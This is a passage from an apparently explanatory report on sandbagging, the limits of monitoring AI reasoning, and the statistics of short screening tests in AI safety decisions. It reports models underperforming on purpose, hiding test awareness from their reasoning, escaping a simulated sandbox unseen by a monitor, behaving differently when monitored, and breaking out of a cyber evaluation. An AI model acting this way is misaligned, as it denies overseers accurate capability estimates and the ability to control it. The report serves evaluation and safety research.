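Evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this works only if the model writes down the relevant thoughts. According to figures cited by Donnelly and colleagues, when AISI asked Claude Opus 4.6 after each interaction whether it had been in a test, the model identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11% for Opus 4.5, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

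In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without showing any work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Deciding to get a question wrong probably takes much less reasoning than solving a 40-minute problem, so a capable model might not need to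 write anything about it.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The tests didn't measure how often models do this without being told to.

Models will probably become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve, according to Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

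Watching only a model's actions isn't an adequate substitute. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's least secure simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. These runs used a pre-release version without safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. Sandbagging gives such a monitor even less evidence, because a wrong answer isn't a suspicious action.

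### Sandbagging without instructions

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told or trained the models to underperform. There is much less evidence about models that do so on their own. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. According to the law firm CMS, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models can sandbag when prompted but reported no evidence that they try to do so spontaneously.

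Niyigaba and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which Meinke and colleagues put models in artificial scenarios where underperforming was useful, but didn't directly tell them to underperform. Some models did so anyway, which shows that they can work out the strategy for themselves. The experiments don't show how often models would do this in an ordinary evaluation.

凤凰网 reports that in more recent testing, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored, and names Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Such a difference means evaluators can't assume that a test score also applies outside the test, even if the model isn't sandbagging.

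The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that sandbagging is rare. The 2025 report covers older and less capable models. The auditing game also showed that experts can spend weeks on a sandbagging model and still judge it safe.

A model could also underperform without any strategy. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers might cause this by accident when they try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse could have a similar effect if it replaces open refusals with poor answers. Evaluators who use a low-refusal version should therefore check both that it has stopped refusing and that its answers have improved.

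### Which assumptions fail

Deliberate underperformance can break several of the ability model's assumptions. For each one, evaluators have a check that recovers some of the lost information.

| Assumption | How sandbagging breaks it | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The model shows its full ability on the test | An even drop replaces θ with θ − δ | Past estimates, or fine-tuning on a correct demonstration |
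| Each item has the same properties for every model | Selective underperformance makes some items harder for one model | Person-fit statistics and answer positions |
| Answers are independent once ability is taken into account | The model may hold back after a trigger or as its score rises | Random item order, with a check for changes during the test |
| Success becomes more likely as ability rises | More capable models may be better at recognising tests and holding back | Fine-tuning the calibration models as well |

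The first assumption, that the model is trying its best, is the most important because no analysis of the answers alone can replace it. If it might be false, evaluators can treat the ability estimate as a lower limit. Suppose a short test gives an estimate of 0.5, and the evaluator thinks the model could be underperforming by 0 to 2 logits. The model's real ability is then between 0.5 and 2.5, and its chance of success on a task of difficulty 2 is between 18% and 62%, before allowing for ordinary estimation error.

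Fine-tuning can raise the lower end of this range. If the estimate rises to 1.5 after training on one demonstration, the lowest plausible chance of success for the fine-tuned model rises from 18% to 38%. The upper end stays at 62% unless the evaluator has reason to believe the training recovered all the capability the model was withholding.

The new estimate is also harder to compare with earlier models' estimates. If the calibration models had no such training, the demonstration may have made some items easier for the new model than for them. Evaluators would need to fine-tune at least some of the calibration models in the same way, which would use up some of the time and money the short test saves.

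## Using a short test in a safety decision

A developer could use a short test to monitor checkpoints during training, to decide which models get a full evaluation, or to replace the full evaluation. A wrong result has different consequences in each case, so the test can be good enough for one use and unsafe for another.

In monitoring, the developer mainly looks for sudden changes. A test that reads ten points too low on every checkpoint will still show a jump, and a jump it misses may show up at the next checkpoint. A false alarm only means the developer has to look more closely. But the test has to respond to real changes, so the activation probe that predicted a six-point fall when a damaged checkpoint had lost 21 points would be a poor monitor.

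When a developer uses the test to select models for a full evaluation, false alarms waste evaluators' time. Misses are much worse, because the developer may release a dangerous model without testing it further.

If the short test replaces the full evaluation, no later test can correct a missed danger or a false alarm, so the result has to put the model on the right side of the danger threshold. A false alarm also becomes more serious, since it may delay a harmless model or lead to unnecessary safeguards.

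### A screening example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 checkpoints, and 20 of them have a dangerous capability. The short test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the dangerous checkpoints, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of the others.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 |
| Not dangerous | 98 | 882 |

The developer runs 116 full evaluations instead of 1,000, or 88% fewer, even though only about one flag in six is correct.

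Suppose sandbagging cuts the test's sensitivity to 40%. The test then flags eight of the 20 dangerous checkpoints and clears the other 12. Total flags fall only from 116 to 106, so the developer probably wouldn't notice. Person-fit checks might catch some of the 12, but their detection rates of over 90% were measured on models told to refuse more, not on models hiding knowledge.

When dangerous checkpoints are assumed to be rare, most of the reassurance from a negative result comes from that assumption rather than from the test. Even with the sandbagging, 98.7% of the cleared checkpoints are harmless, but 98% of all the checkpoints were harmless before testing. A test that cleared every checkpoint would be right 98% of the time and miss all 20 dangerous ones.

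That assumption is weakest for a new model that is much stronger than its predecessors. The table shows the chance that a cleared model is dangerous, depending on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test.

| Chance before the test | Chance after clearance, 90% sensitivity | Chance after clearance, 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |

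Whether 1.3% is low enough depends on how much harm a miss would do. Suppose a developer would run up to 100 full evaluations to avoid one miss, and a full evaluation always finds the capability. A full evaluation is worth running whenever the chance that a checkpoint has the dangerous capability is above 1%. At 90% sensitivity, the developer can skip full evaluations of the cleared checkpoints. At 40%, it would be better to evaluate all 894 of them, because avoiding the 12 misses would justify up to 1,200 evaluations.

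Repeated testing helps only if the errors are independent. If five checkpoints from the same training run are dangerous, a test with 40% sensitivity would miss all five about 8% of the time, provided its errors are independent. But if the model has learned to sandbag, the test could miss all five for the same reason.

### Why a small median error can still be unsafe

Given five known scores, BenchPress predicted new models' other scores with a median error of about five points, so half of the errors were larger than that.

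Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it would score at least 50% on a hacking benchmark, and the forecast is 44%. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a median absolute error of five points means a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. The true score then has about a 21% chance of being 50% or more.

The developer can allow for this with an upper prediction bound, a value that the true score should rarely exceed. The 95% bound is the forecast plus 1.645 standard deviations, or about 56% in this example. The developer skips the full evaluation only if this bound is below 50%, so it runs the full evaluation on this model.

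The right bound depends on how serious a miss would be. If the developer would run up to 100 full evaluations to prevent one miss, it should accept at most a 1% chance of a miss, which means using the 99% bound.

| Cost of a miss, in full evaluations | Bound | Forecast must be below (median error of 5 points) | Forecast must be below (median error of 2.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, the forecast itself | 50% | 50% |
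| 20 | 95% | 38% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 33% | 41% |

A developer who clears every model with a forecast below 50% is in effect assuming that missing a dangerous model is only twice as bad as running a full evaluation. If the developer instead clears a model only when the upper bound of its forecast is below 50%, less certain forecasts lead to more testing. With a 95% upper bound, a model with a forecast of 40% skips the full evaluation if the median error is 2.5 points, but not if it is 5 points.

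Real errors may not follow a bell curve, so a developer might prefer to build the bound from the errors in past forecasts. With 19 past forecasts, the 95% bound is the new forecast plus the largest past underestimate. A 99% bound needs at least 99 past forecasts. Either bound assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones. Regressions missed by more than 13 points on average for models much stronger than the calibration set, so a bound based on past errors could be far too low for such models.

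Upper bounds are even less reassuring for tasks that no model has attempted. In the earlier example of a 27% forecast with a standard error of about one logit, the 95% upper bound is 67%. If the model could also be hiding 1.5 logits of ability, the bound rises to 90%.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses a general capability index, called AECI, as a warning sign. It introduced the index with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic wanted to track how fast its models were improving, partly to check whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

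The index combines results from Anthropic's own benchmarks with Epoch AI's public data, which supply most of its 300 or so models. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. A model can get a value from any subset of the benchmarks, with wider error bars when the subset is small.

To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to its best models' index values before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose by 15 points a year before the date and 30 after it, the slope ratio would be 2. The range of 1.86 to 4.3 given earlier comes from three choices of date. The calculation uses only models that set a new high, so it has few data points.

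Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The published error bars come from 100 recalculations, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, this method gives error bars about half as wide as ones based on the usual sampling error, unless someone rescales them, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the published error bars indicate.

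The slope also doesn't show why progress sped up. After the index prompted an investigation, Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains to human work, but it withheld the details as sensitive. In deciding that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, Anthropic gave the most weight to staff's everyday experience of using the model, not to the index.

Later data led to a similar dispute. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the improvement rate of OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement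 learning for reasoning. Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same change, made later, and the measured slope fits either explanation.

### Cheap measures that trigger or waive full testing

Some developers already use a simple measure to decide whether a model gets a full evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip the full assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad tests such as GPQA, because they treat the early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. Some developers also exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, except for models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

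Developers can also skip a full assessment by comparing the model with another one. They may accept a model if it is less capable than one they have already judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one whose safeguards they will copy. Modest gains may not trigger more testing when a model is far from a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that near the threshold, benchmark scores become a less reliable guide and a small gain could be important.

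Other rules instead lead to more testing. Many developers may decide in advance that a certain performance gain or length of time will trigger a fuller assessment, even if the model seems far from dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an unexpectedly low score may justify more testing, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. It says developers may choose to test too many models rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test.

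If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Early signs during training also led the company to hold a 24-hour alignment review before making Mythos Preview widely available to staff, the first time it had held such a review.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply safety duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were the most capable at the time. A rule based only on training computation could therefore miss the models it is meant to cover. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

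Pretraining loss also takes little compute to measure. It shows how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can better understand and monitor their models.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures from the post:

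| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If a developer fully evaluated only models with a loss below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would get a full evaluation and the more capable o3 would not. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who related loss to capability using only earlier models would have missed that gain.

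The relation may have changed again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than in previous years. 机器之心 reports that the general capability index didn't speed up nearly as much.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead. According to 机器之心, developers would use loss as an early warning and a capability index to measure the finished model. They would also test specifically whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test the strongest unreleased models.

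### The case for screening

The main advantage of a short test is that a developer can run it often. If a model can cross a danger threshold at any time and evaluators test it every 30 days, they will detect the crossing an average of 15 days after it happens. With daily tests, the average delay is half a day. If a test shows a jump in capability, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the training run instead of waiting for a release evaluation.

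Frequent tests also cover models that the public never sees. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in August, September and November 2026. The last scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A rule that requires testing only before release wouldn't apply to any of the three, even though someone could steal them or staff could lose control of them.

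Smaller auditors could also afford to run a short test. Outsiders often depend on what a developer lets them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A university group could run a short test through a commercial interface and publish every result. But the scores would reflect the product's safeguards, so the group would still need access to a low-refusal version to forecast capabilities.

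### The case against replacing the full evaluation

A short test can't reveal kinds of failure that its designers never considered. When OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the evaluators learned something that no score on calibrated questions would have shown. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that new abilities such as computer use may need a separate assessment, even if the model scores below the frontier on ordinary benchmarks.

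Supporters of short tests can reply that full evaluations also miss dangerous capabilities, and that developers can fully evaluate a random sample of the models they clear. In the sandbagging example, fully evaluating 10% of the 894 cleared checkpoints would give a 72% chance of finding at least one of the 12 dangerous ones. A 20% sample would raise this to 93%, and the developer would still run only about 285 full evaluations instead of 1,000. But this works only if the full evaluation can detect the capability, and a sandbagging model might underperform on that too. Random sampling also does little for a developer that releases only a few models a year.

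Another objection is that developers may start to aim for the test result itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to any text containing one. Subtler changes, such as a new training objective, could raise the measured loss without any clear intent to cheat.

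机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that making loss look worse costs a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. But lowering a general capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results. A short test of hazardous tasks is closer to loss in this respect. Few customers would notice if a model failed 50 particular questions about weapons, so a developer could train it to fail them while keeping most of the underlying capability.

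Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any hidden capability. They expect that people would notice blatant cheating and improve the standard over time. For a short test, auditors could also keep the questions secret and draw a new set each time. These measures would make cheating harder, but the extra work would offset some of what a short test saves.

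Leaked questions cause errors in both directions. If only the new model has seen them, its ability estimate will be too high, which for a dangerous capability leads to a false alarm. If only the calibration models have seen them, the questions will look easier than they are, and the new model's estimate will be too low. Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to leaks because they tend to reuse the most informative questions. Evaluators can replace old questions regularly, but they then need results from other models to calibrate the new ones. For hazardous tasks, they therefore need to keep running the full evaluation on at least some models.
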